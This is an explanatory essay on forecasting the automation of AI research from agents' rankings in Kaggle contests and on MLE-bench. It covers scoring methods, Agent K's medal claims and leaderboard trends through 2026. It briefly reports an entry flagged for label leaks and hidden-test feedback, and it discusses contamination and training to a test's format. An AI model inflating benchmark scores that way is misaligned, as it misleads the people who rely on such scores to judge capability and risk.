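# Forecasting the automation of machine learning research from competition performance trends

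## Machine learning competitions, AI research and leading indicators

In a machine learning competition, teams build predictive models for a set task, and a fixed metric on hidden test data determines their ranking. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from example data instead of following hand-written rules.) The best-known host is Kaggle, a website that Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, *Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). For most of Kaggle's history, nearly all the competitors were people. Since 2024, researchers have also entered agents or scored them against the leaderboards of past competitions. An agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that works through many steps on its own, writing code, running it and reacting to the results.

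AI agents' standing against human teams in machine learning competitions, measured by rank, percentile or medal, has risen quickly. Building models is a good part of AI researchers' work, so the rise suggests that AI systems may soon do the research that produces better AI systems. How reliable this forecast is depends on what the competitions measure and how much of AI research resembles them.

### How a competition runs

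The host describes the problem, chooses a metric and prepares the data. Competitors get a training set, which includes the answers, and a test set, which does not. In a contest on house prices, the training set lists houses with their features and sale prices, and the test set lists other houses without the prices. Each team trains a model, predicts the missing prices and uploads the predictions, and the platform scores them. In some contests, teams submit the model instead, and Kaggle runs it on a machine with no network connection.

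*How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) describes how the host also splits the test set into a public and a private part, without telling competitors which rows belong to which. A live leaderboard shows scores on the public part throughout the contest. The final ranking, called the private leaderboard, depends only on scores on the private part, which stay secret until the contest closes. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a European Space Agency contest on Kaggle that used 33% of the test data for the public leaderboard and 67% for the private one, and allowed three submissions a day and up to two final entries per team.

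The secrecy matters because a team that submits day after day can end up fitting its model to the public part. Bönisch and Losaria describe a drastic case, the M5 Forecasting contest, in which teams predicted 28 days of sales at Walmart. Many of the top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, on the theory that sales would climb in June as they had in earlier years. In June 2016 sales did not climb. The inflated forecasts overshot, and those teams sank on the private leaderboard. Most contests are calmer than that. Bönisch and Losaria put the average gap between public and private scores at 5–10%. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, cite earlier research in which the public order of teams predicted the private order remarkably well. (They wrote the paper at Kaggle, so they have an interest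 in the matter, but the research they cite is other people's.)

A contest usually lasts weeks or months, and the teams talk to each other throughout. Sculley and colleagues report a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured Kaggle competition in a single year, and competitors often publish their code. So the final leaderboard, which Kaggle uses to award bronze, silver and gold medals, records what many teams achieved while reading one another's ideas. Much of that material stays online and can end up in the training data of later language models.

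### Kaggle as a yardstick for AI

*Benchmarking LLM Agents on Kaggle Competitions*, a forum post by a former data scientist, describes an early test of whether ChatGPT could do their old job. In a beginners' Kaggle competition on predicting house prices, ChatGPT wrote the scripts, and the data scientist ran them and pasted the output back into the chat. The first two runs crashed, but the third placed in the 55th percentile of 4,480 participants. When asked to do better, ChatGPT replaced its random forest (an average over many decision trees) with gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and searched for better settings. These changes raised it to the 71st percentile, but another round of changes made the result worse.

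The author saw several attractions in a proper benchmark along these lines. Training a model to do as well as possible on a given dataset is one of the core skills of a data scientist, and Kaggle had enough contests to supply thousands of ready-made tasks. The leaderboards also included human results, which is probably the main attraction for a forecaster. A forecaster can interpret "ahead of 71% of entrants" directly, but would need to know how people do on the same problems to interpret "70% of problems solved". The author warned that the tails of a leaderboard probably include cheats and people who barely tried.

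*Benchmarking LLM Agents on Kaggle Competitions* also lists reasons against such a benchmark. It might leave little room to measure improvement, since a chatbot had already outperformed most entrants in one contest. The author guessed that harder contests would leave plenty of room, but had not checked. A good public benchmark might also help developers build stronger agents, and so speed up the progress it was meant to monitor. One reader asked in the comments whether models could still be tested on closed contests, and whether the standard for comparison could be kept fixed.

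OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) runs AI agents on 75 finished Kaggle competitions and compares their scores with the original human leaderboards. In the first headline result, which OpenAI announced on 10 October 2024, the company's o1-preview model reached at least bronze-medal level in 16.9% of the competitions using a scaffold called AIDE. A scaffold is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools and organises its search for better solutions.

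Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues built the benchmark to understand the risk that automated engineers would accelerate AI research. They proposed it as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which specify the capabilities that call for stronger precautions. They worried that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the most capable models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone learns to secure and control those models.

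They also wrote that a model which solved a large share of the 75 contests could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks as well. Nearly all of the forecast depends on this belief, but none of their experiments tests it. There is some reason to hold it, since some of the contests were open scientific problems when Kaggle ran them. According to Sculley and colleagues, competitors in a contest on how fast mRNA vaccines degrade improved the state of the art by 25% within four weeks. The hosts then confirmed that the solutions worked on much longer RNA sequences than the contest had included. But the hosts had already chosen the question, the data and the metric.

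### What AI research consists of

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D). The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition that includes research on safety and security.

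Toner and colleagues divide the work according to the two main research jobs at leading AI companies. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and collect data. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the available computing power. The two jobs overlap in practice, and Toner and colleagues say that nobody has a detailed, widely accepted account of what the work involves.

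The same division can appear in a Kaggle contest. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, the data scientist Andrey Lukyanenko describes a three-month contest on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells, in which his team came 93rd out of more than 6,000. Agents wrote essentially all of Lukyanenko's code and did most of the debugging, while he chose what to try and which direction to take next. This is one competitor's account of one contest, but it illustrates a limitation of leaderboards, which rank a team and its agents together and so don't show how much the agents contributed.

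"Automation" also needs care, because the word covers a wide range. Toner and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D, up to full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a similar range, from using a model to suggest hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers.

AI reached the low end of this range some time ago. At the CSET workshop, one machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken hours by hand, and an employee of a leading AI company described generating about a thousand training environments with internal AI tools. The high end is still a goal, and OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A forecast that AI research "will be automated" by some date is very vague unless the forecaster specifies a point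 on this range.

### From rankings to automation

Written out in full, the inference from competitions to automation goes like this:

1. Agents' rankings in machine learning competitions are rising.
2. So AI systems are getting better at machine learning engineering.
3. So they can do more of the work of AI research.
4. So the automation of AI research is near.

Each "so" can fail separately, and for different reasons.

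An agent's competition ranking is an imperfect measure of its engineering skill. The ranking can rise because somebody gave the agent more computing time, more attempts or a better scaffold around an unchanged model. It can also rise through contamination, where the model saw the task, its solutions or its data during training, or through a label leak, where a flaw in the prepared files reveals test answers. The choice of contests matters too, since some kinds suit agents better than others, and in offline replay the agent competes with teams that had only the tools available at the time. Live competitions, which are still open when the agent enters, avoid several of these problems because nobody has yet published the solutions. A strong live result is therefore good evidence of engineering skill, but it does not support the later steps in the inference from rankings to research automation.

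A different objection applies to inferring research ability from engineering ability. Open-ended research requires someone to find the question, the data and the measure of success, all of which a competition supplies. An agent could therefore win every Kaggle contest fairly without showing that it can find them itself.

If agents can do a growing share of research work, how soon research is automated depends on the remaining share. Toner and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, to describe one way this could happen. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the project runs 2.5 times faster, and further progress in engineering will not speed it up any more.

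Some workshop participants expected a much more dramatic change, in which AI does a growing share of the work and the faster progress itself removes the bottlenecks. In a third scenario, progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so human researchers stay central even as the field speeds up.

Rising competition results are consistent with all of these views, so they do little to decide between them. People who expect rapid automation can point to the growing list of tasks that agents handle. Those who expect a plateau can reply, as Toner and colleagues note, that the tasks AI can now do may be unusually easy to delineate, describe and assess. Kaggle contests are among the easiest tasks to delineate and assess. The historical record might help, particularly if it shows whether earlier high rankings came before any automation of research. AutoML, software that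 chooses and tunes models automatically, existed well before language-model agents.

### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the event of interest and so helps predict it. For example, builders apply for permits before they build, so economists can use a jump in applications to help forecast next year's construction. The number of completed houses is a trailing measure of the same activity.

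Toner and colleagues count benchmarks among the leading indicators of AI R&D automation because capability precedes adoption. A company cannot hand work to a system that is unable to do it, and even a capable system takes time to fit into the way people work. Toner and colleagues class information from inside AI companies as a trailing indicator. This covers how companies divide spending between staff and computing, whom they hire and lay off, and how large the tasks are that researchers delegate. These measures change only once automation is under way, and some change late. For example, a company might sideline its human researchers well before this showed in its hiring and layoffs. Companies may also be reluctant to release the data, but its great advantage over benchmark scores is that it describes real use.

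The lead may be shorter than this suggests. Toner and colleagues also report that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, so the company may have already begun adopting it by the time a score is published.

Besides moving before its target, a leading indicator should track that target, keep the same meaning over time, be hard to inflate, and have room left to rise.

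Chan, Padarath and colleagues are cautious about how well AI R&D benchmarks, including MLE-bench, represent real research, which has vaguer objectives, longer timescales and messier feedback, and involves coordination across projects. They conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but may not show how far away it is. This seriously limits the use of these scores for forecasting when automation will arrive.

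Competition rankings are comparable across years only if the same rank implies the same ability each year. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that results depend on the task setup and the scaffold, which makes scores from different setups hard to compare. In live contests, the human baseline also changes. Lukyanenko's team competed with agents writing most of the code, and if many other teams now do the same, beating the median team is a different and harder task than it was in 2019.

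Benchmark scores can also be inflated because developers have a strong incentive to train for tests that people watch. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents open-source models, describes a pipeline that converts Kaggle competitions into tasks in the style of MLE-bench, matching the data layout, submission interface and agent workflow to the setting in which the models are evaluated. This is legitimate and may well make the models more useful for data science. But a model trained on the test format will tend to score higher than an equally able one that was not, and readers cannot tell from the score alone how much reflects practice and how much reflects general skill.

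Rankings are especially prone to ceiling effects, because nobody can finish above first place. An agent that climbs from the 55th percentile to the 71st has visibly improved, but one already in the 99th could become far more capable and barely move. Other evaluations have reached their ceilings quickly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had saturated all of the company's cyber capability tests by early 2026. Harder contests would restore some room for improvement, as would human opponents who use agents themselves, but both would also change what a given rank means.

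## How an automated system is ranked against human teams

Most published comparisons between agents and human teams, including MLE-bench's, use offline replay, in which the agent attempts a contest that has already finished. The agent's rank therefore depends on choices the researchers make, such as which test data to use, how long the agent may work, how many tries count and how to combine contests with different metrics, so two groups can run the same agent on the same contests and report quite different standings.

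### How MLE-bench replays a competition

For each of the 75 contests in MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues at OpenAI collected the description from Kaggle's website, the data, and a snapshot of the private leaderboard taken between May and August 2024. They also wrote a program for each contest to calculate its metric, so they could grade submissions on their own machines.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest closes, so nobody outside Kaggle can score a submission against them. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, which comes with answers, usually holding back 10% of it. The agent therefore has slightly less training data than the human teams had, and its score comes from different examples. This probably matters little for a dataset with a million rows, but one contest, on analysing images of kidney tissue, had only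 eight training images, and three of them became the new test set.

Chan and colleagues checked that the old and new test sets were comparable by confirming that the sample submission Kaggle gives to competitors scored similarly on both. They expect agents' scores to be comparable with human scores, especially on average. In a later conference talk, however, they said that comparisons with the human baselines are "not apples-to-apples".

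An attempt begins when the agent receives the description and the data in a sealed-off software environment. It has 24 hours and a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU, a mid-range chip for training models. It must train a model and write the model's predictions to a file. The rules forbid it to fill in answers from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. It can check the file's format on a local server as often as it likes, but the server does not return a score, whereas human teams on Kaggle can often make up to five scored submissions a day. When the attempt ends, the grading program scores the file and compares the result with the leaderboard snapshot.

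An agent that doesn't produce a valid submission gets no medal, and this was common in 2024. With the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview produced a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts and OpenAI's older GPT-4o in 54.9%. Results also vary from run to run, so Chan and colleagues repeated each experiment at least three times and averaged the results.

Other researchers have since used different time limits. *MLEvolve* (2026) gives its agent 12 hours per contest and *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) allows six, though both use the same 75 contests. The time limit affects scores somewhat. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues gave it 100 hours instead of 24. *Praxist* (2026) compares agents only within its own hardware and grading setup, and leaves out the public MLE-bench leaderboard because its entries follow different conventions. A forecaster fitting a trend to published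 scores can't be that strict, but should at least check the time limits.

### What a medal requires

Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on how many teams took part. MLE-bench applies them to all 75 contests, including some that never awarded medals.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | First 10 places |
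| 250 to 999 | First 100 places | First 50 places | First 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | First 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

Chan and colleagues say that the thresholds vary so that a given medal always reflects a similar level of achievement. To earn bronze in a contest with 81 teams, an agent must finish 32nd or better, beating about 60% of the field, while in a contest with 3,330 teams it must beat 90%. The gold cut-offs in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) range from 5th of 50 teams (the top 10%) to 16th of 3,330 (the top 0.5%). Stricter percentage cut-offs for larger contests make some sense, because a huge contest probably attracts more people who barely try, but it would be surprising if the thresholds cancelled out that difference exactly.

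A medal is also weak evidence of how good the model is in absolute terms. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* puts the gold cut-offs on a scale where 0 is the score of a do-nothing prediction and 1 is a perfect score. Gold required 0.997 in one contest on tabular data, but only 0.102 in a contest on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where nobody could predict well.

MLE-bench's main metric, the medal rate, is the percentage of attempts that earn bronze or better. In October 2024, o1-preview earned medals in 16.9% of attempts (9.4% gold, 4.1% silver and 3.4% bronze) and finished above the human median in 29.4%. Most of its medals were gold, which is not what one would expect from an agent improving gradually on every contest at once. It seems to have done very well on some contests and failed at most of the others.

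### One attempt or several

The medal rate rises if the agent gets more than one try at each contest. Chan and colleagues measure this with a statistic called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts earns a medal. Suppose an agent has made *n* attempts at a contest and *c* of them earned medals. Then

pass@k = the average over all contests of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, all failed.

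For example, suppose two of an agent's 16 attempts at a contest earned a medal. Its pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%, and its pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. If none of the attempts had earned a medal, both would be zero.

Across the whole benchmark, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt (pass@1) to 34.1% with eight (pass@8). GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one. A forecaster who compared one year's pass@1 with the next year's pass@8 could therefore see the score double even if the model had not changed.

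Pass@k counts a contest as a success if any of the k attempts would have earned a medal, but identifying that attempt requires the hidden test answers, which a competitor doesn't have. Chan and colleagues argue that extra attempts are realistic because tasks like these have an automatic metric, so a user can run the agent many times and keep the best result. This holds if the user can tell which result is best. In the 100-hour experiment, GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell over time because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one. o1-preview's 34.1% is therefore best read as an upper limit on its medal rate with eight attempts.

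*ScienceFlow* (2026) handles this well. Its main result is the medal rate per run. It also reports that its agent earned a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 contests, but labels this figure as purely descriptive.

### Percentiles and HumanRank

Medal rates don't measure progress below the medal cutoff. An agent can improve from the 20th percentile to the 80th in a large contest without earning a medal, but moving up a few places near the cutoff can earn it one.

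Agents can also be ranked by average percentile, the share of human entries that an agent beats. *MLE-World* (2026) shows that this measure and the gold-medal rate can rank agents differently. On its 17 tasks, AIDE won gold in 11.8% of runs and a method called Fusion in 5.9%. But Fusion produced valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its average percentile was 10.4 points higher. Twelve of the 17 tasks produced no golds, and a single task with a small leaderboard accounted for more than half of the total. For a forecaster who wants to know whether agents can work unsupervised, Fusion's reliability probably matters more than AIDE's extra golds.

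Percentiles also have a weakness. When many teams have nearly the same score, a small improvement can change a system's percentile a lot. In a contest on converting written English into its spoken form, *MLE-World* found that an accuracy of 0.964 ranked at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th, so an improvement of 2.6 percentage points overtook about two-fifths of the teams.

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, use a version of the percentile called HumanRank. Their benchmark contains more than 200 Kaggle contests, 150 for training agents and 50 for testing them. If a submission ranks at position *p* among *N* entries, its score is

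*s* = 1 − *p*/*N*

Qiang and colleagues calculate HumanRank separately for the public and private leaderboards and take the average. A submission that ranked 200th of 1,000 on the public leaderboard and 300th of 1,000 on the private one would score (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. They wanted a reward for training agents as well as a way to test them. Medals are too coarse for that because a mediocre agent that gets slightly better still receives none, whereas HumanRank rises with every place gained.

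In 2025 tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest HumanRank of eight models. It scored about 62% on a set of easier contests from MLE-bench, and between 38% and 43% on other tabular, language and image contests. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the better of two runs on each task. The agents could also see scores for their submissions while they worked, which MLE-bench does not allow.

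HumanRank also depends heavily on the scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on MLE-Dojo with two scaffolds. The model scored 9.6 with MLE-Dojo's own simple agent and 37.7 with AIDE. A claim that a model beats 38% of people is therefore incomplete unless it names the scaffold.

### Ratings across many contests

A percentile doesn't account for how strong the competitors are, although beating 80% of a beginners' class is much easier than beating 80% of a group of experts. Rating systems are meant to correct for this. The best known is Elo, used in chess, which raises a player's rating after a win, and by more if the opponent was strong.

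Elo is designed for two-player games, but Kaggle contests can have thousands of players. Ebtekar and Liu (2021) designed Elo-MMR for such contests in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*. They assume that each player has a hidden skill and that performance in any one contest equals that skill plus random variation. The final ranking shows the order of the performances but not their size.

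Elo-MMR begins by estimating how well a player must have performed to finish where they did. In the simplest case, with no ties and equally reliable ratings for all opponents, the estimate is the value of *p* that solves

Σ F<sub>j</sub>(*p*) = number of opponents beaten, where F<sub>j</sub>(*p*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*p* − μ<sub>j</sub>)/δ</sup>)

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is opponent *j*'s rating before the contest, and δ reflects how much performances vary. F<sub>j</sub>(*p*) is the probability that a performance of *p* beats opponent *j*, so the sum is the average number of opponents that performance would beat. Suppose δ is 100 and every opponent is rated 1500. A player who beats three-quarters of them has an estimated performance of about 1610. Against opponents rated 1700, the same finish implies about 1810. Elo-MMR then moves the player's rating towards the estimated performance.

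The system needs a large field to estimate performances precisely. It also assumes that each player has a single skill level, which is doubtful for some people and for agents, which may be excellent at tabular data and poor at images. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Qiang and colleagues publish Elo ratings too, including 1257 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier MLE-bench contests, but they calculated them from matches between the eight models, so these ratings don't show how the models compare with people.

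### Distance from the winner

Medals, percentiles and ratings all depend on the order of finish, and ignore how far apart the competitors were. DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions with social aims, uses a measure that takes the distance into account. Its senior data scientist Justin Chung Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, calls it "progress to first":

progress to first = (agent's score − benchmark score) / (winner's score − benchmark score)

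The benchmark is a simple worked solution that DrivenData gives to all competitors at the start. An agent that matches it scores 0%, one that matches the winner scores 100%, and one that does worse than the benchmark scores below 0%.

Clark tested two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, each in its own company's coding tool. Both received the same prompt, the competition documents, the benchmark solution and 24 hours with a single mid-level consumer GPU. When an agent stopped early, the testers usually typed only "Continue". They also had to give the agents a target score in the prompt and insist that it was possible, and impossible targets worked as well as realistic ones. Without this, the agents trained a couple of models and stopped.

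Conser-vision is a practice contest on recognising animals in wildlife photographs. In Flu Shot Learning, also a practice contest, entrants use survey-style tabular data to predict who got vaccinated. Goodnight Moon was a prize contest on scoring recordings of young children's literacy exercises. The table shows each agent's chosen final submission and, after the arrow, its best submission. DrivenData's contests do not award Kaggle medals, so the medals shown are those that Kaggle's thresholds would give for these ranks.

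| Contest (entrants) | Agent | Rank: chosen → best | Progress to first: chosen → best | Medal by Kaggle's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conser-vision (573) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51 → 20 | 45% → 60% | Bronze → silver |
| Conser-vision (573) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 20 → 11 | 62% → 75% | Silver → gold |
| Flu Shot Learning (2,277) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 251 → 251 | 93% → 93% | None → none |
| Flu Shot Learning (2,277) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 297 → 297 | 92% → 92% | None → none |
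| Goodnight Moon (37) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 → 19 | −25% → 42% | None → none |
| Goodnight Moon (37) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 19 → 12 | 46% → 52% | None → bronze |

Claude's two practice contests show that the measures can give very different results. In Flu Shot Learning, its model covered 93% of the distance from the benchmark to the winner but came 251st, missing bronze, which went to the top 227 of 2,277 entrants. In Conser-vision, its model covered only 45% of the distance but came 51st of 573, well within the top 100 needed for bronze and one place short of silver.

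This is because the scores are spread differently in the two competitions. Clark notes that the top scores in Flu Shot Learning are very close together, perhaps because the data are too noisy for any model to predict much better. As a result, 250 competitors fit into the last 7% of the distance. In Conser-vision, the leaders were far ahead of nearly everyone else, so an agent could beat 91% of the field and still be far behind the winner.

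Progress to first can mislead, because a weak benchmark makes every entrant look close to the winner and an exceptional winner makes everyone else look far behind. Progress to first is more useful to someone who wants an accurate model, while rank is more useful to someone who wants to know how many people could have done the job better.

The gap between chosen and best submissions is also large, and choosing the best one would have changed the medal in three of the six cases. Clark attributes this to overfitting. The agents made many versions of a model and picked the one that looked best on data they already had, which often did worse on the hidden test. In Conser-vision, Claude planned to use cross-validation, training the model five times and testing it on a different fifth of the data each time, but then used a single split. Clark suspects this came from the agents' general tendency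 to avoid starting long training runs.

The agent's chosen submission is the right one to compare with human results, because human competitors also have to choose before they see the final scores. Its best submission suggests what it might achieve if it judged its own results better. Judging which results to trust is also a large part of research, so an agent's failures at this may be more informative than its rank.

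Codex also did better with more time. When Clark's team ran it on Goodnight Moon for nine days instead of one, its rank improved from 12th to 7th and its progress to first rose from 52% to 66%. By Kaggle's thresholds, that would raise its medal from bronze to silver.

### Agent K and the title of Grandmaster

In November 2024, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues at Huawei posted *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*, a paper on an agent called Agent K. Grandmaster is Kaggle's highest title and requires five gold medals. The researchers have since revised the paper and renamed it *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024).

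The revised version has a new title, reports more medals and makes a more modest claim. According to an account of the first version on the Chinese-language site Zeeklog, the researchers tested Agent K on 65 contests and credited it with the equivalent of 16 medals (six gold, three silver and seven bronze). The revised version covers 81 contests and reports 29 medals (nine gold, eight silver and twelve bronze). It also gives Agent K an Elo-MMR rating of 1694, which is slightly above the median for Kaggle Masters, the level below Grandmaster. That rating puts it in the top 18% of 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same contests.

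Agent K submitted its predictions through Kaggle's own interface, so they were scored on the original test data. Grosnit and colleagues point out that this is an advantage over MLE-bench, where a high rank on a newly made test set might not match the rank on the real leaderboard. They also chose Agent K's final submissions the way a human team has to. If a contest allowed two final entries, for example, they took the two with the best public scores and counted whichever did better on the private leaderboard.

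The medals are harder to defend because Grosnit and colleagues calculated 21 of the 29 for contests that awarded none, including a house-price exercise for a machine learning course. They acknowledge that such contests attract a different level of commitment. In contests that did award medals, Agent K's results would have earned four golds and four silvers, one gold short of the requirement for a Grandmaster.

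The choice of contests probably helped the agent as well. Zeeklog describes the 65 contests in the first version as those the agent could set up by itself and make at least one submission to. If so, contests it could not set up or submit to did not count against it, whereas in MLE-bench they would have counted as failures.

Agent K's medals show where it would have placed in contests that had already closed, some of them more than ten years earlier. Even the eight medals from contests that awarded them had gone to other people. Agent K's rivals could not study its progress on the leaderboard and respond, as they would have in a live competition. Agent K could also use models released after each contest's deadline, and it kept only 19 of its 29 medals when Grosnit and colleagues excluded those models. They write accurately in one caption that Agent K "would earn" medals, but elsewhere in the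 paper they describe the same results as "earning medals in featured Kaggle competitions".

A title like Grandmaster also suits agents poorly because it depends on a total number of medals. A person may spend months on each contest, so five golds imply a high rate of success over years of work, but an agent can attempt 75 contests at once and finish in a day. Chan and colleagues point out that o1-preview averaged seven golds per pass through MLE-bench, more than a Grandmaster needs, even though it earned no medal in 83% of its attempts. They add that the datasets differ and that not all of the contests awarded medals.

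## How fast the scores have risen, and why

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for MLE-bench, and other groups have added their own agents to it since May 2025. It is the longest dated series of medal rates on a fixed set of contests. The table shows OpenAI's first entry and some of the records that followed. (The leaderboard gives o1-preview 17.1%, slightly more than the 16.9% OpenAI first announced.)

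| Date | Agent | Model | Hours per contest | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
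| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models from three companies | 24 | 77.8% |

Nobody added an entry between October 2024 and May 2025. New entries then broke the record twelve times in under nine months. The gap was probably due more to a lack of entrants than to a lack of progress, since AI companies released several stronger models during the gap.

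Disarray raised the record by 16 points in a month, but it is one of two entries marked as using label leaks. The maintainers later moved it to a separate table, which the developer warlockee (2026), in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, attributes to its use of feedback from the hidden test set. The best unmarked entries in mid-February 2026, PiEvolve and MLEvolve, both scored 61.3%. A forecaster can therefore include the marked entries or exclude them, and the series that includes them ends 16 points higher. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, seem to use the lower series when they describe a rise from 17% to "over 60%".

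The maintainers paused new submissions in April 2026 because of concerns about fairness and leakage, according to Jin and colleagues. OpenAI plans a second version of the benchmark with repaired contests and will list its scores separately from the old ones.

Newer results therefore come from developers' own papers and websites. *Cobra Agent*, a web page from the startup Dalpha, reports a score of 79.1% for March 2026, using two Gemini models. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung asked the maintainers to list this score, but other users raised doubts about the agent's grading tool, and the request was still open in late April. In August, Huawei's *ScienceFlow* averaged 70.2% over three runs. *Praxist* reported 80.0% the same month, along with 73.3% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Each figure in *Praxist* comes from a single run through the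 75 contests. The 80.0% appears to be the highest published score for the full benchmark.

### Why percentages need a different scale

Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line from 17.1% in October 2024 to 77.8% in February 2026. It rises by 3.8 points a month, so it passes 100% before the end of July 2026, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to convert each percentage into log-odds and draw the line there:

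log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A medal rate of 17.1% has log-odds of −1.58, 50% has 0 and 90% has 2.20. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a straight line on this scale can rise forever while the percentage only approaches 100%. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whether the rate goes from 50% to 67% or from 90% to 95%.

We would also expect roughly this shape if most of the 75 contests are of middling difficulty, with a few easy and a few very hard ones. A steadily improving agent would then gain medals slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. For instance, if the log-odds of a medal rise by a steady 0.18 a month, the medal rate climbs by about 4.5 points a month around 50% but only 1.6 points a month around 90%.

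Log-odds also make gains at different levels comparable. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE, the medal rate rose by 8.5 points, from 8.6% to 17.1%. PiEvolve gained about the same number of points, from 52.0% to 61.3%, when its developers doubled its time. In log-odds, the first gain is about twice the second.

### Models, scaffolds and computing time

Leaderboard scores have risen because of better models, better scaffolds and more compute. Comparing entries that differ mainly in one of these gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

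| What changed | Comparison | Medal rate | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | o1-preview, from AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1% → 22.4% | 0.33 |
| Scaffold | DeepSeek-R1, from ML-Master to InternAgent | 29.3% → 36.4% | 0.32 |
| Model | AIDE, from GPT-4o to o1-preview | 8.6% → 17.1% | 0.78 |
| Model | R&D-Agent, from o1-preview to o3 with GPT-4.1 | 22.4% → 30.2% | 0.41 |
| Model | R&D-Agent, from o3 with GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 30.2% → 35.1% | 0.22 |
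| Model | MLEvolve, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% → 65.3% | 0.17 |
| Time | PiEvolve, from 12 to 24 hours | 52.0% → 61.3% | 0.38 |
| Hardware | *ScienceFlow*, from one GPU to two | 63.6% → 70.2% | 0.30 |

Among these entries, the score rose by 18 points, or 0.96 in log-odds, from AIDE with o1-preview to R&D-Agent with GPT-5. About a third of that gain came with the change of scaffold from AIDE to R&D-Agent, both using o1-preview, and two-thirds came with the switch to GPT-5. GPT-5's share is probably an underestimate, because its run had 12 hours per contest and the others had 24.

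The pairs are only roughly matched, though. AIDE ran on an A10 GPU with 36 processor cores and R&D-Agent on an older V100 with 12, and developers may revise a scaffold between entries without changing its name. OpenAI's tests from October 2024 allow a better comparison because one group ran them all. GPT-4o, a weak model, evidently depended a great deal on its scaffold. It earned medals in 1.6% of attempts with a scaffold called MLAB, 4.9% with OpenHands and 8.6% with AIDE.

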